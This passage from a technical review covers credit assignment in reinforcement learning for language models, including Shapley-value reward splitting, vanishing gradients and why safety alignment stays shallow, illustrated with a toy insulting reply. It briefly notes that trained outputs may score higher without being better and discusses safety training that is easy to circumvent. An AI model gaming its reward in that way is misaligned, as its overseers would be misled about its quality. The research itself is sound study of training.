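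A program can pass many tests and still be far from correct. In one problem, a program with an unsuitable method passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a nearly correct program failed them all because of one slip. In 57% of 392 problems for which no sampled program was fully correct, partial marks rewarded at least one program with the wrong approach and penalized at least one that needed only a small repair.

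Weighting the tests can help. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most tests are easy, so rewarding the share of tests passed mainly rewards programs for passing more easy ones. Their method gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, gives less weight to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others, and adds a reward for complete success. With up to four attempts per problem, a model trained this way solved 40.4% of a set of competition problems, compared with 31.6% for GRPO and 29.4% for rewarding the unweighted share of tests passed. All tokens in an attempt still get the same credit.

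Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, assign credit within a text, but the text they train on is a set of tests. They run the tests on mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small deliberate fault. A test's score is the share of mutants it is the first to catch, minus the average share for the set. In their example, three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. After scaling, tokens in the first test gain 0.13 in credit, and those in the other two lose 0.06 and 0.07.

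If two tests catch the same mutant, either would have been enough, and the earlier one gets all the credit. This is partly deliberate, because redundant tests take time to run and maintain. The trained model caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, compared with 31.3% and 4.67 tests for the strongest rival. (The method also gives a bonus to short sets of tests, so the token-level credit can't claim the whole improvement.)

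Giving all the credit to the earlier test can also penalize the best test. In the example, the third test might catch all 42 mutants on its own, which would make it the only test worth keeping. It would still receive the largest penalty because it comes last. If the model had written it first, it would have been the only test to gain credit.

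## Dividing a reward by Shapley values

In the last example, the best test lost credit only because it came last. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging each part's credit over every order in which the parts could have come. Two tests catch each mutant, and each of the two comes before the other in half of the orders. The first two tests therefore get credit for 20 and 1 mutants instead of 40 and 2, and the third, which catches all 42 on its own, gets credit for 21 instead of none.

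### An average over every order

Let $v(S)$ be the worth of a set of parts $S$, meaning the outcome when only those parts are present. The Shapley value of part $i$, out of $n$ parts that together form the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds when it joins the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those parts come before part $i$.

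Take the reply "You idiot, people from Norland are thieves", which is harmful if it contains the insult $A$ or both halves of the accusation, $B$ and $C$. A harmful set of phrases is worth 1 and a harmless one 0. In each order, the phrase that makes the reply harmful gets the 1:

| Order of adding | $A$ (insult) | $B$ ("people from Norland") | $C$ ("are thieves") |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
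| $A$, $C$, $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, $A$, $C$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, $C$, $A$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$, $A$, $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$, $B$, $A$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Deleting one phrase at a time gives all three a zero, because it measures only what a phrase adds after the other two, when the reply is already harmful. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which a phrase is added before the others have made the reply harmful. Scoring the partial text as the model writes it, as RED does, uses only one of the six orders. Unlike the degree of responsibility, which was 1/2 for every phrase, the Shapley value gives the insult a different score from the two halves of the accusation.

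Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each part's shares are added too.

Some methods use the name "Shapley" loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which deals with teams of agents, presents its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but its formula subtracts the reward without one agent from the reward with all of them. Removing one phrase at a time in the same way would again give each phrase of the reply zero credit.

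### Dividing a reward model's score

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, used Shapley values to train language models on human preferences. The parts are the tokens, phrases or sentences of a reply. The worth of a set is the score that a reward model gives the reply when blank spaces replace everything outside the set. Each part's share then becomes a reward at its last token. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward at token $t$ is

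$$R_t = \alpha\,\phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,r_t.$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the share of the part that ends at token $t$, or zero if no part ends there. The ordinary reward $r_t$ is the score of the whole reply at the last token and zero before it. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for two of their tasks and to 1 for the other, where the shares replaced the ordinary reward completely.

In one film review, the word "moving" received +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while the words in "disturbing to sit through" received negative credit. Attention-based credit instead divides the score according to the reward model's attention to each token. It can't give negative credit, and in this review it gave a large share to the final full stop.

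The three tasks were writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 small, summarizing posts from the website Reddit with Pythia-1B, and following instructions with OpenLLaMA-7B. All methods used PPO. The average scores over five runs, which one of SCAR's researchers also gives in a thesis proposal (Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*), were:

| Task | One reward at the end | Equal split over tokens | Attention-based credit | SCAR |
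|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the kind of reward model that the training optimized for, so part of the gain could come from outputs that score higher without being better. Separate language models therefore compared the outputs in pairs. They chose SCAR's summaries over those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and over those from attention-based credit 60.3% of the time. For responses to instructions, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%, a modest advantage.

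### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The shares of a reply add up to its original score, so its total reward is the same as before, and the policy that maximized the expected total still does.

This is true of any division that adds up to the score, including the equal split, which did worse than a single final reward on instructions. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer Shapley values over the others.

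Shapley shares can also distort PPO training, even though they add up to the total reward. When PPO evaluates a token, it ignores the rewards before it. This is harmless with RED because those rewards are already settled, but Shapley shares are not settled until the reply is finished. Suppose a reply contains one sentence that is enough to earn a reward of 1. If the model stops there, the sentence gets the full 1. If the model makes the same point again in a new sentence, each sentence gets 1/2. The total is the same, but after the first sentence, stopping brings no further reward and repeating brings 1/2, so training could favor repetition.

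I expect this to matter most for long texts. SCAR's reviews had at most 24 new tokens and its summaries at most 53, which leaves little room for repetition.

### What stands in for a missing phrase

Every share depends on the reward model's scores for text with parts removed. Zhang criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial replies, which reward models do not see in training. The same criticism applies to SCAR, because text with a gap, such as "You idiot, ____ are thieves", is at least as unfamiliar as a reply that breaks off halfway. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the reward model can score text with gaps meaningfully.

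Like a wrong value estimate, a wrong score for a fragment changes the shares but not their sum. Suppose the reward model gives "are thieves" by itself a harm score of 0.4 instead of 0. The shares of $A$, $B$ and $C$ then change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

Blanks work even less well with a program that checks only the final answer to a math problem. A set passes if and only if it includes the line stating the answer, so that line would get all the credit and the reasoning would get none. Cao and colleagues accept that their method may not suit such rewards.

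They write that the worth of a set should ideally be the expected reward when the model fills in the missing parts. The reward model would then score ordinary text. But this requires generating new text for every set, and the model might write the missing idea again, which is the problem of preemption.

### Grouping the phrases

A reply with $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets, too many to score unless $n$ is small. Cao and colleagues therefore compute Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for parts that belong to groups. A parser arranges the text into nested groups. The method tries different combinations within a part's own group, but keeps or blanks every other group as a whole. This reduces the number of scores from $2^n$ to roughly $n^2$.

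Grouping saves computation, but it also changes what the method computes. If $B$ and $C$ form a group, only the four orders that keep them together count. The insult then gets 1/2 and the halves of the accusation get 1/4 each. If $A$ and $B$ form the group instead, the shares of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. $C$, "are thieves", is again a concealed cause because it now joins either before both other phrases, when there is no accusation to complete, or after both, when the reply is already harmful.

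A parser is unlikely to make that mistake here, since "people from Norland are thieves" is a single clause, but it could easily do so when the two halves of an accusation are in different sentences.

### Equal shares for opposite arrangements

Even exact Shapley values can't distinguish overdetermination from joint causation. Either insult in "You idiot, you fool" is enough for harm, while "People from Norland" and "are thieves" are harmful only together. Each phrase gets 1/2 in both replies.

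For two parts, the interaction term separates the cases:

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

| Reply | Worth of each phrase alone | Shapley values | Effect of deleting one phrase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two insults | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | None | −1 |
| Two halves of an accusation | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Harm disappears | +1 |

The difference matters for training because Shapley credit would penalize "people from Norland" as heavily as "you idiot", even though only the insult is harmful in other contexts.

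For larger sets, the corresponding quantity is the Möbius term

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S),$$

which is what the parts in $T$ produce together beyond everything their smaller combinations explain. The three-phrase reply has only three terms that aren't zero: +1 for the insult, +1 for the pair $B$ and $C$, and −1 for all three phrases. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. The insult gets $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$, and each half of the accusation gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$.

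The −1 represents the overlap between the insult and the accusation. It belongs to all three phrases because the accusation needs both $B$ and $C$, and neither alone overlaps with the insult. The insult's pair terms with $B$ and with $C$ are therefore zero, so a researcher who computed only pair terms would miss that the insult has a backup.

### Interactions between roles in a search agent

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, measured such terms in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, to find out which skills account for the improvement after reinforcement learning. They divided everything an agent writes into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and stating the answer. For each text, the trained agent filled some roles and its untrained version filled the rest. Four roles allow only 16 combinations,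 so they ran them all, on 1,000 questions from each of two collections.

For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, training raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of fairly simple questions, by 19.5 percentage points. When the trained version filled only one role at a time, the separate gains added up to 34.6 points. All six pair terms were negative, and the largest were −8.9 for reasoning with answering and −7.3 for deciding with answering. The roles overlapped, presumably because training either of two roles was enough to correct some of the same answers.

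Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern. Trained reasoning alone gained 0.1 points and trained decisions alone lost 2.5 points, but their pair term was +8.8, so together they gained 6.4 points. The Shapley values do not show this difference between the models. They give reasoning 10.3 points for Llama and 9.1 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, although trained reasoning alone gained 0.1 points for Llama and 11.7 for Qwen.

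Terms for three or four roles are harder to interpret. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, reasoning, deciding and answering have a joint term of +7.7, but Chandradevan and colleagues warn that this may offset the large negative pair terms rather than reflect real cooperation among the three roles. Repeating a measurement can also change accuracy by about one point. A pair term combines four measurements, so its typical error could be about two points, and the error for the term with all four roles could be about four. The −8.9 and +8.8 are clearly larger than this noise, but many of the smaller terms are not.

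The terms are also averages over 1,000 questions, so a pair term near zero could mean either that two roles work independently or that they overlap on some questions and depend on each other in others.

### Valuing remarks by continuing the conversation

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to conversations in which each speaker has a private goal, such as selling furniture above a certain price. It divides the reward among the agent's remarks. To value a set of remarks, the method keeps only those remarks and the partner's replies to them, runs the conversation from there to its end twice, and averages the scores. This avoids scoring a text with blanks in it, but a remaining reply may still refer to an offer that was removed.

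In one example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia's four remarks get Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the 3 points gained compared with starting with no history. The method then rescales these values to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The rescaled values no longer add up to the gain, and Mia's last remark gets 0 even though it helped a little. Rescaling also gives the best remark in a failed conversation the same score of 10 as the best remark in a successful one.

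A second model learns to predict these scores and supplies the rewards for training. Feng and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately with Qwen2.5-7B on 14 difficult scenarios, where GPT-4o played the partner and graded success from 0 to 10:

| Method of assigning credit | Score |
|---|---|
| A language model divides the final score | 6.68 |
| Continued conversations, each remark valued alone | 6.89 |
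| Shapley values, using the final score | 6.96 |
| Both (SAVOIR) | 7.18 |

The differences are small for a sample of 14 scenarios, and the paper gives no margins of error. The third row is also hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues write that this version used the final score of the full conversation as the worth of a set. Taken literally, this description gives every set the same worth, so Shapley values would not distinguish one remark from another.

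As with other forms of regeneration, an offer gets little credit if the agent would soon repeat it.

### The cost of trying the combinations

For a text with 16 parts, the methods need roughly these numbers of evaluations:

| Method | Sets to evaluate | For 16 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one part at a time | $n + 1$ | 17 |
| SAVOIR's sampling | $12n + 2$, up to 200 | 194 |
| SCAR's grouping | About $n^2$ | About 256 |
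| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 65,536 |

SCAR runs its reward model once per evaluation. SAVOIR needs two continued conversations per evaluation, or 388 conversations for 16 remarks. SAVOIR's example gives 98 sets for 16 remarks, which does not match its formula. Preparing SAVOIR's reward model took 20 hours on two processors, compared with 56 hours for the reinforcement learning that followed.

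Using larger parts saves the most computation. On summaries, 1,000 training steps of SCAR took 48 processor-hours when each part was a single token and 7 when each part was a phrase. The two versions earned similar rewards, though Cao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each.

Sampling random orders works well in some cases where random deletion fails. If a reply contains ten insults, deleting parts at random almost never removes all ten. But in any order of adding them, exactly one insult comes first and gets the credit. After 100 random orders, each insult's share would typically be between 0.07 and 0.13, close to the true value of 0.1.

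Exact Shapley values take little computation when researchers already know how the parts combine. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to offer several suggestions, with a reward equal to the rating of the best one. For ratings of 5, 4 and 3, the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and computing them takes only sorting and arithmetic. The method then multiplies each value by the number of suggestions to keep the updates a similar size.

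On a set of programming problems, this method scored 51.0%, compared with 46.5% for GRPO and 41.8% for a rule that gives the whole reward to the best suggestion and splits ties equally. Because each program either works or doesn't, Shapley values and the best-suggestion rule both divide the reward equally among the working programs and give the others nothing. The 9.2-point gap between them therefore can't be evidence for Shapley values and must come from something else, such as the multiplication or chance.

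### A fair share or a causal finding

One can reasonably object that Shapley's conditions describe a fair division rather than causation. No fact about the reply makes the insult responsible for exactly two-thirds of the harm. Weighting every set of other phrases equally, instead of every order, would give shares of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The sampling score of Urbaniak and colleagues gave 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Under all of these rules, all three phrases contributed and the insult contributed most, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

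Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that Shapley credit can be causal if the worth of a set of actions comes from rerunning what happened. Their method replaces some of an agent's actions and keeps the other actions and the original randomness wherever the rerun still matches the original. Each difference in worth then measures how the outcome would have changed, and an action that could not have changed the outcome gets no credit. This answers half of the objection, since the differences are causal but the weights used to average them are still a convention.

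The credit for an action also depends on what replaces it. In one example, an agent in a small grid fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When random moves replaced the agent's actions, all the steps got similar credit. When the replacements came from a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway.

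The training experiments used small artificial tasks, not text. In one, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row. The method learned longer chains than the other methods tested, but it did worse as the chains grew, because random replacements nearly always broke the chain and most reruns received no reward. This could be a serious problem for long mathematical solutions in which every step is necessary.

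A Shapley value of zero also does not show that a part had no effect. Consider "You are not unwelcome here", with "not" and "un-" as the parts. The sentence is polite with both or neither, and rude with only one. Each part adds rudeness when it is added first and removes the same amount when it is added second, so both get a Shapley value of zero. Yet deleting either one from the full sentence makes it rude, so the single-change test identifies both as causes. The interaction term is −2, which shows that the two parts cancel each other.

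## Harmful replies that can go wrong in more than one place

A training method can improve a model without identifying causes. If every token of a reply gets the same credit, based on one score for the whole reply, the average update is correct whether the causes of harm are joint, preempted or overdetermined. But when a reply can go wrong in more than one place, the correct update can be so small that the model learns almost nothing from it.

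### One score is enough on average

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for a reply $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the model writes it. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$ over all possible replies. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Therefore

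$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average update when each token's credit is the reward of the whole reply. The derivation doesn't depend on which tokens caused the reward, and the credit given to idle tokens averages to zero.

Subtracting the prompt's average reward from every credit leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward has only two possible values, this division changes the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction, ignoring step-size limits and length adjustments.

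Multiplying each token's credit by an importance weight can break this guarantee. Suppose replies to a prompt earn 0.2 on average, but one reply has started well. Its next word is equally likely to be "First", which leads to success 60% of the time, or "So", which leads to success 50% of the time. Their average credits are 0.4 and 0.3, so training correctly favors "First". If "First" has a weight of 1 and "So" has a weight of 2, the weighted credits are 0.4 and 0.6, and training favors "So", the worse word.

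A weight that depends only on the text before the token can't cause this reversal, because it is the same for both words. The weights that Khandoga and colleagues use depend on the passage itself, so they could cause it.

*CREDO* (2026) describes a method that keeps the guarantee. It predicts credit from written criteria, then reruns the task to correct some of the predictions. The estimates are right on average if the reruns restore the earlier state properly and certain sampling assumptions hold. The paper leaves open whether the method improves performance over simpler predictors and extra sampling.

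### An insult and an accusation

Suppose a reply contains an opening remark, which insults the customer with probability $p_1$, and a closing remark, which accuses a whole people of a crime with probability $p_2$. The two are independent, and either makes the reply harmful. The chance of harm is

$$H = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Suppose also that a separate parameter $\theta_1$ controls the opening, with $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$. The gradient is then

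$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta_1} = p_1(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is how much the chance of an insult responds to the parameter. The factor $1-p_2$ is the chance that the closing remark is harmless, which is the only case in which the insult changes the verdict. If each harmful passage has a probability of 0.99, the results are:

| | Safe replies | Gradient on one passage | Groups of eight with safe and harmful replies |
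|---|---|---|---|
| Only one passage | 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| Two passages, either enough for harm | 0.01% | 0.000099 | 0.08% |
| Two passages, harm needs both | 2% | 0.0098 | 14.9% |

Adding the accusation makes the gradient on the insult 100 times smaller. Only about one group in 1,250 contains both safe and harmful replies, and GRPO learns nothing from the rest. In a group with exactly one safe reply, GRPO gives that reply a large credit of 2.65, but such groups are still rare. Even with 64 replies per group, only 0.64% of groups would contain both safe and harmful replies.

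Better sampling can't remove the whole problem. Even with exact gradients and tiny steps, lowering both probabilities from 99% to 50% would take about 48 times as long as making the same reduction with only one passage.

A more accurate causal test of the same verdict wouldn't help either. If we replace the insult with a polite remark and let the model continue, the reply becomes safe only 1% of the time, because the accusation nearly always follows. This 1% is the same factor of $1-p_2$ that appears in the gradient. Both the test and the gradient are correct, since the verdict depends very little on the insult as long as the model keeps making accusations.

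The pattern reverses when harmful passages are rare. If each passage has a 0.01 probability of being harmful, the gradient is 0.0098 when either is enough to make the reply harmful and 0.000099 when both are needed. This reversal matters less for safety, because harm that needs both passages occurs in only one reply in 10,000.

### When rewards hardly vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$,

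$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's replies, $L$ is the length of a reply, and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model that nearly always fails can learn as slowly as one that nearly always succeeds. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.1 with one passage and 0.01 with two.

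Razin and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation tasks. In three tasks, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. On NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension task, prompts with more varied rewards had larger changes in reward during reinforcement learning (correlation 0.48). In supervised training on correct answers, the correlation was only 0.05.

Slow learning could also have come from too little sampling. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs whose rewards hardly varied, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on them.

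On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate or making the model's choices more random gave no meaningful improvement. A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the final test reward from 0.116 to 0.544. A phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labeled examples gave 96% of the training reward that a full phase gave. If such a phase raised the chance that each remark in the insult example is harmless from 1% to 10%, one reply in 100 would be safe and 7.7% of groups would contain a contrast, the same share as with a single passage.

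These models were small and are now old, but GRPO has the same limitation. Mishra and colleagues prove that the size of its update grows with the standard deviation of the reward, and note that this concentrates training on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the update is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, performance had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better model also fails every attempt on fewer problems.

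### A ceiling on each token's credit

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, derive a limit for individual tokens. They measure how much a token $a_t$ reveals about the reward $R$, given the text $s_t$ before it. This quantity, called mutual information, can't exceed the token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write:

$$I(a_t; R \mid s_t) \le \mathcal{H}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

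A token that the model was certain to write carries no information about the outcome, because it would have been there either way. A token's entropy is the most information it can carry about the outcome, and overdetermination can leave it far below that limit. If we treat the opening remark as a single choice with a 99% chance of an insult, its entropy is 0.081 bits. When that remark alone decides the verdict, it carries all 0.081 bits of information about it. When the reply is also 99% likely to contain an accusation, which would be enough for the same verdict, the opening remark carries only 0.0007 bits. If the reply already contains an insult, a closing remark with a 50% chance of an accusation has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the verdict.

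High entropy may still be a useful guide to where learning is possible. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on successful solutions. Training on only the low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on only the high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy on competition problems.

Their training method gives high-entropy tokens more credit and low-entropy tokens less, but it limits each adjustment to a fraction of the original credit. If all eight replies are harmful, the original credit is zero, so the adjusted credit is zero too.

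### Why safety training mostly changes the opening

So far, the model could avoid harm only by changing both remarks. In practice, it can also avoid both by refusing to answer. Suppose it refuses 1% of the time. The gradient on refusing is about 0.0099, 100 times the gradient on either remark, so training mostly teaches the model to refuse. Once it refuses 99.9% of the time, the gradient on the insult has fallen to about 0.0000001. When it does answer, both remarks are almost as likely to be harmful as before.

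Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in real models when they compared safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma with the base models. On harmful answers to 330 requests, the next-token predictions of each model's two versions differed much more over the first few tokens than later.

The opening words alone can largely determine whether a reply is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to teach it to start one.

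Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives where the training signal goes when the reward depends on the whole reply. Let $h(s_t, a_t)$ be the expected harm once the model has written token $a_t$ after text $s_t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{a_t}\big(h(s_t,a_t),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

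The covariance at a position is zero if every token the model might write there leads to the same expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which this is always true, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

An opening can settle the outcome in two ways. After "You idiot", the reply is harmful whatever follows. After "I cannot help with that", a harmful continuation is possible, but the model almost never writes one. Later text gets no credit in either case. The lack of credit after a refusal leaves a gap in training, because the model rarely continues a reply that opens any other way.

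Young concludes that standard training can't change behavior deep in a reply. This follows only if the opening settles the outcome, which Young assumes in the proof but doesn't establish for real replies. If a model often begins politely and becomes abusive in its last sentence, the horizon is at the last sentence, and training can change the behavior there.

Young also acknowledges that positions share parameters, so training on openings can change later text. Young predicts that these changes won't help a model recover from a harmful start, but doesn't test this.

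The derivation concerns rewards averaged over replies that the model writes itself. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for training on fixed examples of refusals, or on pairs of good and bad replies. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of it, and high-probability tokens produce small updates.

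The proof assumes that later tokens have a probability close to 1. In measurements on 256 requests, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the researchers describe it as around 0.5 for later tokens. At 0.5, the push towards the correct token is still half its maximum. The argument can therefore explain why updates get smaller later in a reply, but not why they would nearly disappear.

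The training data may contribute too. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features distinguishing preferred replies from rejected ones are often concentrated in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many parts of the text.

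### Judging each passage separately

Labeling each harmful passage avoids the need to ask whether changing one passage would change the verdict. If the penalty is the number of harmful passages, the expected penalty in the example is $p_1 + p_2$, and the gradient on the insult is

$$p_1(1-p_1) = 0.0099.$$

The accusation no longer affects it. About 14.9% of groups of eight now contain different scores, compared with 0.08% under the all-or-nothing verdict.

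This changes the goal as well as the credit. A reply with one insult now scores better than a reply with an insult and an accusation, although the original verdict was the same for both. That seems sensible here, but simple counting would also score one serious threat better than two mild insults, so the labels need weights for severity.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected such labels for answers to factual questions. Annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unverifiable. They also noted information missing from the answer as a whole. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The resulting language model made fewer errors of every type than one trained on people's preferences between whole answers.

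Collecting the labels took about six minutes per question, no longer than collecting the preferences. Annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore gave rewards for whole sentences or parts of sentences rather than for individual tokens.

One of their rules could still hide a cause, because annotators had to check a passage for false claims only if they hadn't already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. A sentence that was both irrelevant and false could therefore be marked only as irrelevant, and training might make it relevant but leave it false.

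Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score. The highest score among four outputs averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward for the whole text and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Each sentence's reward was the change in the score of the text so far, so a second toxic sentence could get almost no penalty, as with other credits based on changes in value. The result supports more frequent rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether labeling each sentence independently solves overdetermination.

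Independent labels can also miss joint causes. If the two halves of an accusation are in different sentences, an annotator who judges one sentence at a time may mark neither.

### Separate criteria for one reply

A rubric, or list of criteria, separates kinds of failure without requiring people to mark every reply. A judge might check separately whether a reply insults the customer and whether it accuses a national or ethnic group of a crime. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses tasks with several instructions to compare two ways of turning such judgements into a reward for the whole reply. One gives a reward only if the reply meets every criterion, and the other gives a reward in proportion to the share of criteria met.

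The all-or-nothing reward did better in 15 of 21 comparisons across three models. This is consistent with the calculation above, which predicts a problem only when nearly every reply fails. Before training, these models already met every criterion on 22% to 83% of the test prompts, so most groups probably contained both successes and failures.

When the reward is the share of criteria met, a reply that breaks only the rule on insults scores the same as one that breaks only the rule on accusations, although they need different corrections.

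The paper's own method therefore trains a second model to predict which tokens matter for each criterion. Those tokens gain credit if the reply meets the criterion and lose it if the reply doesn't. For each criterion, the method subtracts the reply's average credit from each token's credit and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the results over all criteria and adds half of that average to the ordinary GRPO credit.

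Suppose a ten-token reply contains a two-token insult and a two-token accusation, each of which breaks a separate criterion. If the second model identifies both passages perfectly, the four harmful tokens get −0.75 each and the other six get +0.5 each, before halving. The tokens get these values even if every reply in the group is equally harmful and the GRPO credit is zero. The method can therefore penalize both passages when neither a single-change test nor the whole-reply reward would.

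The six harmless tokens get positive credit as a side effect of subtracting the average, which shows that the credits no longer give the exact gradient of any reward for the reply. A similar problem may arise when a reply contains no insult, because every token then has a relevance close to zero, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation could turn meaningless differences into large credits.

In the experiments, the method beat the strongest whole-reply rewards by an average of 2.5 percentage points in the share of prompts with every instruction met, and used 8.5% more computation. The gain depended on identifying the right tokens. On one test with Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 85.2%, equal credit 83.0%, and random weights 70.4%.

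Omissions are harder to locate. One criterion required the reply to begin with "My Answer:", but the reply began with "Answer:". The second model gave low relevance to every token because the text that mattered was missing.

*CoRT*, a method from 2026, calculates the probability of each token in a reply twice, once with the criteria in the prompt and once without them. It needs no second model. Tokens whose probability changes most get more of the GRPO credit. This raised scores by an average of 4.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. But CoRT only multiplies existing credit, so it can't help when every reply in a group has the same score.

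These probability changes may also fall on the wrong tokens. This happened in He and colleagues' work on CSCR, although their prompts stated the outcome instead of listing criteria.

*TRCA* (2026) describes a method for agents that scores individual steps against criteria and adds these scores to the credit for the outcome. If every attempt has the same outcome, the agent learns mainly from the step scores. Like separate labels on passages, this method works only if the judge recognizes a harmful step without relying on the final verdict.

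### Practicing recovery

Another remedy is to train on replies that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, the trained model's predictions differed from the base model's at later points in harmful text, and its safety training often became harder to circumvent.

These examples work without a contrast between sampled replies because they show the model what to write. Training should cover only the recovery, since otherwise the model would also learn to write the harmful opening.

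Reinforcement learning from the same starting point needs a different reward, because an all-or-nothing verdict on the whole reply is the same whether or not the model stops after "You idiot". If the judge scores only the text after the insult, the gradient on the accusation is $p_2(1-p_2)$, or 0.0099 in the example.

Young proposes a more direct penalty, which applies whenever the model fails to write a recovery token such as "Sorry" after a harmful start. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to a penalty of strength $\beta$ is to raise the probability of a recovery token from $p_0$ to

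$$p = \frac{p_0 e^{\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\beta}}.$$

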